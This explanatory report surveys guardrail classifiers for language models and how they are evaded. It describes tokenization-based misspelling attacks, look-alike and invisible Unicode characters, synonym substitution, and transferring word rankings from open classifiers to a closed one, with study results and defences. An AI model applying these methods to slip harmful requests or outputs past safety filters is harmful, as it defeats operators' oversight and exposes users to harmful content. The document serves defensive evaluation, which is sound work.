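# How safety classifiers for language models are evaded, and how guardrail products compare

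## What a guardrail is and how it reaches a verdict

A guardrail is a filter outside a language model that checks the text going in or coming out, and can block either. The language model is called the protected model. Companies that build chat assistants or coding tools on a language model use guardrails to catch requests for harmful material and instructions hidden in documents, and to block harmful answers. Most guardrails are built around a safety classifier, a model that labels text as acceptable or not. Like every classifier, it makes mistakes, so guardrails block some harmless text and let some harmful text through.

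Suppose a user types "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" An input filter first scores the question from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The operator blocks only scores of 0.5 and above, and the question scores 0.12, so it goes to the protected model, which writes a few lines about the task manager. An output filter then scores those lines at, say, 0.02, and the user sees the answer. If either score had reached 0.5, the user would have seen a stock apology instead. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt.

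An input filter can block a request before the protected model uses any computing time on it. An output filter has to wait for the answer, and Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrail methods, that the same detector adds more delay at the output than at the input. But an output filter has more evidence to judge. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes. A test question asking what suicide is scored 0.59 at the input, enough for a block at 0.5, while the model's answer scored 0.03. Checking the answer does not prevent every false alarm. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88, and its ordinary answer scored 0.80.

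Guardrails are easy to confuse with alignment training because both produce refusals. Alignment training changes the protected model. Developers adjust its internal numbers, for instance by having people rate its answers and making the preferred kind more likely, until it tends to decline harmful requests on its own. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged, so operators can update one without touching the other, as Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out in its comparison *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* The two kinds of refusal may look alike to the user, so a careful test has to count them separately. With their filter set to block at 0.5, Cognetti and Krishnamachari recorded 27 of 250 harmless questions as unanswered. The filter had blocked 24 and the model had declined two. The model had given a good answer to the remaining question,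 about pineapples joining political parties, but the researchers' keyword detector mistook it for a refusal.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions other than those its operator or user intended. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise a cake recipe from a web page, and the page contains a line telling any AI system to answer in rhyme, the summary may come back in rhyme. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation explains that this can happen because an application combines untrusted third-party text with the rest of the model's input. A filter that looks for violence or hate would not block the line about rhyme, because it is harmless. An injection detector has to recognise an instruction where only data belongs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's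 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for the third year running in August 2026, although recorded incidents remain fairly few.

### Two designs

The design that needs less computing power is a small text classifier. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a typical example and comes in two sizes, with 86 million or 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both versions belong to the BERT family, an older line of language models better suited to labelling text than writing it. The classifier takes a string of text and returns a label, "benign" or "malicious", with a score. It does not take instructions or a written policy. The examples in its training data determine what it labels malicious, and Meta advises developers to train it further on text from their own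 application.

Prompt Guard 2 also reads only 512 tokens at a time. A token is a piece of text that a model reads as one unit, often a word or part of a word. The program that splits text into tokens, called the tokenizer, is itself a source of trouble. For longer prompts, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. This finds an attack anywhere in a long document, as long as the attack is recognisable from a single segment.

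The other design is the LLM judge, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict on a text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built an influential early example, Llama Guard, from a general model with 7 billion parameters. Its input contains a policy in numbered categories, the conversation so far, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. It replies "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, then lists the categories violated. Assessing the two speakers separately matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is acceptable, but the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

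Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues trained their model to apply the policy it is given rather than a fixed idea of harm. They had an in-house team label 13,997 prompts and responses, and for some examples they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe".

Larger guardrail models use more memory and take longer to run. On the same graphics card, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured 0.44 gigabytes and 12 milliseconds per text for a BERT classifier, compared with 16 gigabytes and 141 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. The difference in time is greater when the judge is a large commercial model. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) timed the larger Prompt Guard 2 model at 44 milliseconds and GPT-5.5, prompted as a judge, at 3.9 seconds, network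 delay included.

GPT-5.5 was also clearly better than Prompt Guard 2 at telling attacks from harmless text. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.897 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.757. Jev came between them in both AUROC and latency, at 0.871 and 191 milliseconds. GPT-5.5's four extra seconds per message is a long delay for a chat product, which partly explains why small classifiers stay in use.

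### From score to verdict

The last step inside a typical classifier produces a single number, the logit, written z. It can be any size and either sign, and higher means more likely harmful. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts a logit z of 0 to 0.5, a logit of 1 to 0.73, and a logit of −2 to 0.12. The guardrail blocks the text if σ(z) is at or above a threshold τ. With the same classifier, it would block a text with a logit of 1 if τ were 0.5 but let the same text pass if τ were 0.765.

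An LLM judge can compute a score in much the same way. Before a language model writes its first word, it assigns a logit to every token it might write, and in Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are one token each. Considering only those two tokens, the probability of "unsafe" is the sigmoid of its logit minus the logit of "safe". The operator can set a threshold on this probability, whereas the written verdict is only a yes or a no. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts the model for a grade from 0 to 9 and averages the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. It does this once for how malicious the request is and once for how benign, then combines the two averages into one score.

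A score of 0.9 is often a poor estimate of the probability that a text is an attack. In tests by Lan and colleagues, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.0107, so the classifier rated them as almost certainly harmless. A standard correction divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. At a T of 5, for example, a logit of −4.6 gives a score of 0.28 instead of 0.01. After the researchers fitted a temperature on separate data, the average score of the missed attacks rose to 0.287, which overstated the classifier's certainty less. All 39,119 of them were still missed at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing by a positive number never changes a logit's sign. It also leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.

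Raising a guardrail's threshold makes it flag fewer harmless texts but miss more harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's input filter left 10.8% of harmless questions unanswered, and 2.4% of 720 prompts labelled harmful received an answer. At 0.765, the figures were 4.0% and 4.6%. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the higher threshold using the same 970 prompts that produced these figures, so it might well perform worse on other traffic. Lan and colleagues wanted their GPT-5.5 judge to miss as few attacks as possible, and settled on a threshold of 0.0527. On the data they used to choose it, the judge missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts.

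Commercial products tend to offer the threshold as a sensitivity setting, and its labels can be misleading. Unit 42 notes that "Low" commonly means the strictest level, as in low tolerance for risk.

Better classifiers reduce both kinds of error at once, as the AUROC figures suggest. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on which policies a filter can enforce, argues that a filter that inspects outputs cannot exactly enforce a rule of the form "never output X" when X is defined by its meaning or effect. The paper recommends writing such a rule as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and adversary. Its result doesn't set a minimum average error, so a guardrail may still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

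### Getting past the filter, and succeeding

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as one that alters an input, often only minimally, so that a classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose. The difficulty depends partly on the attacker's access to the system. An attacker with white-box access knows the system's internals, which under NIST's strict definition include its architecture and training data. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see the outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Many real cases fall between the two. When a guardrail is published openly, an attacker can have more access to it than to the model it protects. For example, anyone can download Llama Guard or Prompt Guard 2 and study its internals, even when the protected model is reachable only through a company's website.

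Getting a text past the classifier is only part of an attack. The protected model may still refuse because of its alignment training, as Unit 42 often observed. The alteration that made the filter misclassify the text may also make the model's answer useless or off topic. Xin and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and a separate judge finds that the answer serves the harmful goal. They observed that some of the more advanced attacks evaded detection but worked less well as a result.

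The share of jailbreaks that get past a filter can be much larger than the share that produce a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues ran nine sets of jailbreaks against a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behind the first version of Prompt Guard. On average, 59.7% of the attempts got past the filter and 16.3% ended in a harmful answer, compared with 23.7% without a guardrail. On two of the nine sets, the filter passed every attempt, so the outcome depended on the protected model. In one of these sets 4.4% of attempts succeeded and in the other 91%, the same rates as without a guardrail.

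Even whether the model answered is a loose measure of harm, because an answer to a prompt labelled harmful can be safe. Cognetti and Krishnamachari took a random sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to such prompts. One of them read the sample and found six safe answers.

Four rates measure these things separately. A hypothetical test with 1,000 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones illustrates them. The input filter blocks 30 of the harmless prompts and 180 of the harmful ones. A tester then alters the 180 blocked prompts, and 45 of them now pass. The protected model refuses 24 of those and misunderstands 9. The output filter stops 3 of the remaining 12 answers, so 9 harmful answers reach the tester.

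| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | harmless texts blocked ÷ all harmless texts | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% |
| False negative rate | harmful texts passed ÷ all harmful texts | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| Evasion rate | harmful texts that pass once altered ÷ harmful texts caught in their original form | 45 ÷ 180 = 25% |
| Attack success rate, end to end | attempts that yield a harmful answer ÷ all attempts | 9 ÷ 180 = 5% |

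Defining success as passing the input filter would give an attack success rate of 25% on the same test. Published studies differ this much in what they count, so an attack success rate means little without its definition. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a judge gives the answer the top mark, 5 out of 5. Xin and colleagues report a baseline success rate that ignores the filters, and a separate pass rate for attempts that neither filter detected.

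Even a false positive rate of 3% can make most of a filter's blocks wrong if harmful prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful in real use, and a million prompts arrive. The filter in the example would correctly block 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly block 29,970 harmless ones, so about 97% of its blocks would be mistakes. Test sets seldom contain so small a share of harmful prompts. In the one that Lan and colleagues used, 88% of the texts were attacks.

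## How word splitting can change a classifier's verdict

A safety classifier's tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The classifier computes its score from those numbers, so two spellings that look almost alike to a person can produce quite different inputs. In June 2025, Schulz, Yeung and Evans of the security company HiddenLayer measured how this affects verdicts in *TokenBreak*. They made small spelling changes to texts that nine classifiers had caught. Two of the classifiers then missed more than three quarters of those texts, and three missed none.

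### Three ways to split a word

Tokenizers keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces, so a model with a limited vocabulary can still handle words that were not in its training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, describes three algorithms for this in its guide *Tokenization algorithms*. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, and T5 and several others use Unigram.

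Suppose a web forum wants to block advertisements for a gadget called a lont. Its classifier has learned that the token "lont" is a strong sign of an advertisement. The tokenizer's vocabulary contains each letter of the alphabet and five longer tokens: "lo", "nt", "blo", "blon" and "lont". An advertiser then mistypes the word as "blont".

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE from a data compression method so that translation systems could handle names, compounds and other rare words. The algorithm starts from single characters, repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new token, and saves the merges in order. To tokenize a new word, it splits the word into single characters and applies the saved merges in the same order.

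Suppose the forum's tokenizer learned the merges l + o, b + lo, n + t, lo + nt, and blo + n, in that order. It turns "lont" from l·o·n·t into lo·n·t, then lo·nt, and finally the single token "lont". It turns the misspelling "blont" from b·l·o·n·t into b·lo·n·t, then blo·n·t, and finally blo·nt. It can't then merge "lo" with "nt" to form "lont" because "lo" is already part of "blo".

WordPiece saves its vocabulary but not the order of the merges. To split a word, it takes the longest token that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder, and so on to the end (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). It keeps "lont" whole but splits "blont" into "blon" and "t", because "blon" is the longest match at the start.

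Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* illustrates two more features of WordPiece. It marks any token that continues a word with "##", so the "t" would be "##t", and "##lont" would be a different vocabulary entry from "lont", with its own number. So even a split right after the "b" would not give the forum's classifier the token it learned. If WordPiece reaches a point in a word where no token matches, it replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token, which makes it sensitive to lookalike characters.

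Unigram compares whole splits. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gave every token a probability, based on how often it occurs, and treated the tokens in a word as independent. The probability of a split is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)

The tokenizer picks the split with the highest product. With some invented probabilities, the three leading candidates for "blont" are these:

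| Split | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| b + lont | 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.00100 |
| blo + nt | 0.01 × 0.03 | 0.00030 |
| blon + t | 0.002 × 0.06 | 0.00012 |

Unigram therefore splits off the stray "b" and keeps "lont". Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* gives a similar example, in which "unhug" becomes "un" and "hug". Unigram usually rejects splits with more tokens because each extra token multiplies the split's probability by another small number.

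### Losing the word and recovering it

With BPE, the forum's classifier receives "blo" and "nt" where it used to receive "lont". Unless its training data included the misspelling, nothing links those two tokens to gadgets. Similarly, Kudo shows that a single vocabulary can encode "Hello World" in several ways, which a translation model treats as completely different inputs.

Word splitting is most damaging when a classifier bases its verdict on very few tokens, as at least one real guardrail does. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) examined the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 for the security company SpecterOps, using a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to a verdict. In a prompt that the guardrail flagged, two ordinary words accounted for much of the verdict.

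A large language model can often put a split word back together, a process that researchers call detokenization. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as single tokens and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then checked at each layer whether the model's internal state at the last piece matched its entry for the whole word. It did so in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. For words with typos (letters swapped, dropped or added), the figure was 66%, which is the better guide to a case like "blont", where the spelling changes along with the split.

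In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how models rebuild a split word. They copied internal activations from runs in which a model rebuilt the word into runs in which it failed. The attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, sends a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. A feed-forward layer then combines that signal with the last piece into something close to the whole word. In the twelve models they studied, this rebuilding took place within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. It can fail even on splits that look sensible. Llama 2 7B handled "ad" + "vanced" well, but after "advance" + "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", as though the "d" began a new word.

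Models can also do whole tasks when words are split in unusual ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, splitting the words at random without changing any letters. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. The three models rank in the same order on ordinary text.

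The models apparently treat odd splits as misspellings. Llama 3.1 repeated more than 90% of oddly split words correctly but did little better than guessing at telling them from misspelled words. Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests, tended to imitate the supposed mistakes and drift into nonsense, while tuned models answered fluently. Users want models to tolerate typos, but the same tolerance means that text altered to get past a classifier can still work on the model behind it.

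Models cope with randomly split words more easily in English than in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the random-split test in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. In those languages, an altered text is probably more likely to confuse the protected model as well as the filter.

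Unusual word splits can also weaken a language model's own safety training, as Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization*. However, the attacker must feed chosen tokens directly to the model, and Chester points out that someone testing an application can normally submit only text.

None of these experiments tested a small classifier and a large language model on the same altered texts, so the difference in size is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gap. Differences in training may matter as much. A language model has to continue or answer all kinds of text, including text with typos, while a classifier's final round of training rewards it for using anything that separates the labelled examples, and a single token may be enough.

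### Nine classifiers, three tokenizers

Schulz and colleagues took their nine classifiers from Hugging Face, three each for detecting prompt injection, spam and toxic comments. For each task, one classifier used BPE, one WordPiece and one Unigram. Each classifier received 1,000 sample texts. An automated procedure then altered the texts it caught and recorded how many passed after the change. The last column below adds these to the texts the classifier missed originally.

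| Task | Tokenizer | Model family | Caught as written | Evasion rate | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | RoBERTa | 62.2% | 2.09% | 39.1% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | DistilBERT | 58.8% | 11.90% | 48.2% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | DeBERTa | 35.6% | 0.00% | 64.4% |
| Spam | BPE | RoBERTa | 98.1% | 4.28% | 6.1% |
| Spam | WordPiece | BERT | 99.2% | 78.93% | 79.1% |
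| Spam | Unigram | XLM-RoBERTa | 99.8% | 0.00% | 0.2% |
| Toxicity | BPE | RoBERTa | 78.4% | 25.26% | 41.4% |
| Toxicity | WordPiece | DistilBERT | 78.5% | 76.05% | 81.2% |
| Toxicity | Unigram | DeBERTa | 87.7% | 0.00% | 12.3% |

On spam and toxicity, the Unigram classifiers were the best of their group both before and after the alterations. On prompt injection, the Unigram detector still caught all 356 samples it had caught before the alterations, but it had missed the other 644 even when they were unaltered. The BPE detector missed 378 samples before the alterations and 391 after, and the WordPiece detector missed 412 before and 482 after. An operator who chose by evasion rate alone would therefore have picked the Unigram detector, even though it missed the most samples.

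Some of those 644 may not have been attacks. The samples came from Mosscap, a public game from the Swiss AI security company Lakera in which players try prompt injections on a language model. The dataset, part of Lakera's *Gandalf* collection, has about 279,000 entries, and players presumably typed some greetings and idle questions among the attacks. Schulz and colleagues do not report checking that each of their 1,000 samples was an attack. They also did not test harmless texts, so the study has no false positive rates. A detector that flagged everything would have had the highest score in the "caught" column, and the BPE detector's lead over the Unigram one could partly reflect a greater tendency to flag any text.

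The tokenizer may not be the only reason for the zeros. Each combination of task and tokenizer has only one classifier, and the nine classifiers also differ in architecture and training. Among the WordPiece classifiers alone, evasion rates run from 11.90% to 78.93%. In the worked example, the Unigram tokenizer kept the decisive words whole but encoded them as mid-word tokens, which have different IDs from tokens that start a word. The classifier still flagged the sentence, so it must have learned to treat both kinds of token alike, and another classifier might not have.

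*TokSuite* (2025) isolates the tokenizer's effect by comparing 14 language models that are identical in every other respect. It confirms that the tokenizer affects how well a model handles irregular text, and that the vocabulary's size can matter less than its design. However, these are general language models, not safety classifiers, and the test uses natural variations in five languages and in technical material, not harmful text written to evade detection.

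The evasion rates measure only whether a text passed the filter. To see whether altered prompts still worked, Schulz and colleagues gave examples, along with the originals, to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. It responded to both versions in much the same way, but Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) acknowledge in *The TokenBreak Attack*, the company's announcement, that the demonstration led to no undesirable output. Spam and abuse are a more serious concern here because they target people, who can easily read past a stray letter.

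News coverage made the method sound far more reliable against AI systems than it was in testing. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it could get past a language model's guardrails "with just a single character change". TechRadar's headline, *This cyberattack lets hackers crack AI models*, did not mention guardrails, although the study tested classifiers and not the language models behind them. The researchers fooled two injection detectors, one on 13 of the 622 samples it had originally caught and the other on 70 of 588. Evasion rates exceeded 75% only for one spam filter and one toxicity filter. Security Boulevard's *Novel TokenBreak Attack Method Can Bypass LLM Security Features* repeated HiddenLayer's advice to choose models with Unigram tokenizers but gave no detection or evasion rates, so its readers could not tell that the Unigram injection detector had caught the fewest samples.

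### The advice to choose Unigram

HiddenLayer's advice is easy to follow because a model's family usually determines its tokenizer. Evans and colleagues list BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa as susceptible, and versions 2 and 3 of DeBERTa as safe. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a DeBERTa model with a Unigram tokenizer, so it should be safe by that rule. But nine days before the announcement, Chester had shown that it could misjudge altered text that a language model still understood.

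This happens because Prompt Guard 2 removes every space from the text before splitting it, presumably so that extra spaces cannot disguise a word. The tokenizer then looks for the most probable split of one long run of letters, and some of the resulting tokens contain letters from two words, even when the text is unaltered. In one of Chester's prompts, "and refuse" became "andre" and "fuse". If a telling word is broken up this way, the classifier loses the token it relies on, much as the forum's classifier lost "lont". The protected model often has a BPE tokenizer that keeps the spaces, so the same words reach it intact.

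Chester gives individual examples but no success rate, and says there is no sure formula for text that the guardrail passes and the protected model always understands. Schulz and colleagues similarly object that the protected model often cannot fully understand text altered this way. Both points affect how useful the weakness is to an attacker. They don't support the rule that Unigram models are safe, because the zeros in HiddenLayer's results cover only the kind of spelling change its researchers tried.

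Unigram's protection also depends on the probabilities in its vocabulary. In the forum example, the split b + lont scored highest because "lont" had a probability of 0.02. If "lont" were rarer, with a probability of 0.005, that split would score 0.00025, less than the 0.00030 for blo + nt. Unigram would then produce blo + nt, as BPE did.

### Repairing a classifier without replacing it

Developers can't simply give an existing classifier a new tokenizer, because it was trained on the old token numbers. Schulz and colleagues therefore tested a way to put a Unigram tokenizer in front of the old one without retraining the classifier. The Unigram tokenizer splits the text first. The program then looks up each piece in the classifier's vocabulary and, if the piece is there, passes on its number. Otherwise the old tokenizer splits that piece further. With the forum's misspelling, the added layer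 would produce "b" and "lont", and the classifier would again receive the token it learned in training.

The researchers measured evasion with and without this layer on the six classifiers that use BPE or WordPiece:

| Task | BPE, before | BPE, after | WordPiece, before | WordPiece, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09% | 0.00% | 11.90% | 0.17% |
| Spam | 4.28% | 4.08% | 78.93% | 29.74% |
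| Toxicity | 25.26% | 18.88% | 76.05% | 22.93% |

The average fell from 33.09% to 12.63%, almost entirely because of the WordPiece models. Evasions of the BPE spam filter fell only from 42 to 40. The WordPiece spam filter's evasion rate fell by more than half, but even with the layer it was still about seven times the BPE spam filter's rate without the layer.

The layer may have a drawback that these figures don't measure. It also changes how ordinary words are split, so the classifier receives sequences unlike those it was trained on. The classifier might then catch fewer unaltered attacks or flag more harmless text. Schulz and colleagues report neither rate, and an operator would need both before switching the layer on.

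Another fix is to train the model on varied splits of the same text. Kudo did this for translation by drawing a new split at random each time a sentence came up in training, and found the clearest gains where training data was scarce or the test texts came from an unfamiliar field. BPE normally splits a given text the same way every time, but *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, describes a version that varies the splits by skipping some merges at random.

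In more recent work, Ghosh and Jyothi also made language models more tolerant of odd splits by fine-tuning them on mixed ones. Training on English alone helped in other languages too. They describe a study from earlier in 2026 in which such training helped against splits chosen by an adversary, without hurting performance on normal ones. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) makes that claim in its title.

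All of this work is on translation systems and general language models, so we can only guess how much it would help a safety classifier. The forum's developers could try it by training their classifier on "lont" sometimes whole and sometimes split into "lo" and "nt", always with the same label. That would train it to recognise the word in pieces when it is spelled correctly. It would help less with "blont", where "lo" becomes part of "blo", so the training data would also need misspelled examples.

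## Altered characters and substituted words

The spelling changes in HiddenLayer's tests used ordinary letters. Other alterations use characters that appear rarely or never in a classifier's training data, such as foreign letters that look like Latin ones. Still others replace a word with a synonym. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guardrails against both kinds of change, five of them on prompt injections. On average, altered characters got most prompt injections past four of those five. Altered words did so for three, including the one that had withstood altered characters.

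### Characters outside the training data

Computers store every character as a number. In Unicode, the standard for almost all the world's writing systems, the Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072, although the two look identical in most fonts. A person can still read "cake" when it is written with the Cyrillic letter, but a tokenizer breaks the word into unusual pieces or replaces it with the "unknown" token. Stray accents and digits in place of letters have a similar effect, as do zero-width characters, which come between the letters of a word but take up no space on the screen.

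As with "blont", the classifier has learned little or nothing about the tokens it now receives. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives this explanation for the errors of a RoBERTa model that detects AI-written text. The model caught every unaltered sample but missed 41% after look-alikes replaced a fifth of the characters.

The protected model has usually learned from much more text than the classifier, in many scripts, and may read the altered version without trouble. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and in six altered forms. According to an LLM judge, the models misunderstood 0.7% of the requests with invisible characters, 6.3% of those with look-alike letters, 36.5% of those with digits in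 place of letters, and 65.6% of those with encoded text. Mistral 7B, for example, mistook a disguised "step-by-step" for the dimensions of an image. The altered versions also added emoji or a question frame, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of each alteration.

Overall, the five models gave harmful help with 22.9% of the plain requests and with a smaller share of the requests in each altered form. Larger models can probably decode more altered text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that some frontier models followed instructions written in invisible characters, mainly when they had software tools.

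### Words that carry too much of the score

A very simple classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights to a starting value to get the logit. Suppose the web forum's classifier starts at −2 and gives "cheap" a weight of 2.5, "gadget" a weight of 1 and "affordable" a weight of only 0.2, because few advertisements in its training data used that word. All other words have a weight of 0.

| Text | Logit | Score |
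|---|---|---|
| Cheap gadget for sale | −2 + 2.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Affordable gadget for sale | −2 + 0.2 + 1 = −0.8 | 0.31 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the forum blocks the first advertisement and publishes the second. Real safety classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but they can depend just as heavily on one or two of them, as Chester found with Prompt Guard 2.

This can happen even when nobody is attacking the classifier. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to reword chatbot answers, kept the versions that the same model judged equivalent, and scored them with six open guardrail models. The scores here run the other way, from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41. Both are refusals, and the word "unsafe" may well have lowered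 the second score.

The researchers counted how often at least one rewording moved an answer's score across 0.5. This happened to at most 0.8% of the answers that any of the six models had confidently rated safe, but to between 36% and 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. Several of the rates for unsafe answers are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers fell into that group and that the exact rates mean little.

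### What the six guardrails missed

Hackett and colleagues, from Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard, tested six guardrails with 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They altered these prompts with twelve character-level changes and with eight automated methods that replaced influential words, mostly with near-synonyms and sometimes with misspellings. Five of the guardrails were open classifiers. The sixth, Azure Prompt Shield, is a closed Microsoft service that returns only a verdict.

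The table gives the share of prompts each guardrail labelled harmless. Figures for altered prompts are averages over the twelve character alterations or the eight word-level methods.

| Guardrail | Injections, unaltered | Injections, characters altered | Injections, words altered | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, characters altered | Jailbreaks, words altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 62.91% | 10.26% | 60.15% | 12.98% |
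| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 95.18% | 1.29% | 51.39% | 24.36% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | 67.87% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 2.76% | 0.00% | 73.08% | 12.66% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.92% | 87.95% | 14.76% | 0.00% | 91.67% | 35.58% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | not tested | not tested | not tested | 12.83% | 72.54% | 65.22% |

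Hackett and colleagues count every altered prompt that the guardrail labels harmless, including prompts that it already missed in their original form. Their averages are therefore not strictly evasion rates and need to be compared with the rates for unaltered prompts. On jailbreaks with altered words, Azure Prompt Shield's 12.98% amounts to about ten of the 78 prompts, and it had already missed eight in their original wording. The unaltered injection rates are a less exact baseline because they match whole numbers out of 650, the size of the set before the researchers removed its jailbreaks, rather than out of the 476 that remained.

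Protect AI's two versions are the most instructive pair because both come from the same DeBERTa model. They share an architecture and a tokenizer, so the difference between them most likely lies in their training. Version 2 cut the average miss rate for altered characters from 77.32% to 20.26%. Much of that improvement came from catching more injections in general, since version 1 had missed 61.69% of them unaltered. Still, altering the characters added roughly 16 points to version 1's miss rate and only about 4 to version 2's. Version 2 still relied on particular words, since altering them added about 52 points to its miss rate and brought it to 67.87%.

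Meta's and Vijil's classifiers had the opposite weakness. They caught almost every unaltered injection and most of those with altered words, but missed the great majority of those with altered characters. Their results with altered words may overstate how well they work, because this study, like HiddenLayer's, included no harmless texts.

The jailbreak figures come from only 78 prompts, so a single prompt can change a figure by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers assumed that an attacker could send unlimited queries. A company that hosts a guardrail can limit requests or close an account, which would especially hinder the word-level methods because they need feedback from the classifier after each change.

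Counting a misclassified prompt as a success also overstates the danger, because some substitutions change what the prompt asks for. Hackett and colleagues checked for themselves that altered prompts still worked, but they say this needs more rigorous measurement. In one example they print, the new word replaces the one that made the request objectionable, so the classifier may have been partly right to let it through.

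### From an open classifier to a closed one

With an open classifier, anyone can estimate how much each word contributes to the score. If a closed guardrail relies on the same words, those estimates also indicate which words affect its score. Hackett and colleagues tested this by repeating the eight word-level methods against Azure Prompt Shield, this time using Protect AI's version 2 to rank the words.

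On injections, the share of altered prompts that passed rose for seven of the methods and fell for one. On jailbreaks, it rose for six, fell for one and stayed the same for one. The paper reports these changes relative to the earlier rate, which makes them look larger than they are:

| Prompts | Relative change | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Injections | −1.01% to +16.78% | −0.6 to +10.3 |
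| Jailbreaks | −18.18% to +33.33% | −2.6 to +3.8 |

The rise of a third means that 12 jailbreaks passed instead of 9, which could easily be chance. The largest rise on injections, 49 more prompts out of 476, is less likely to be chance. Classifiers trained on similar public collections of attacks probably come to depend on some of the same words, though Hackett and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. They also tested only one pair of guardrails, so the study doesn't show how well rankings carry over in general.

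### Tests since then

The guardrails may have changed since Hackett and colleagues tested them, because the researchers began telling vendors about the problems in February 2024, more than a year before publishing. The closest thing to a retest is *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which includes 405 injections with look-alike letters, zero-width characters or digits in place of letters. Protect AI's version 2 caught 90.6% of them at its default threshold, which fits its low average evasion rate in the earlier study.

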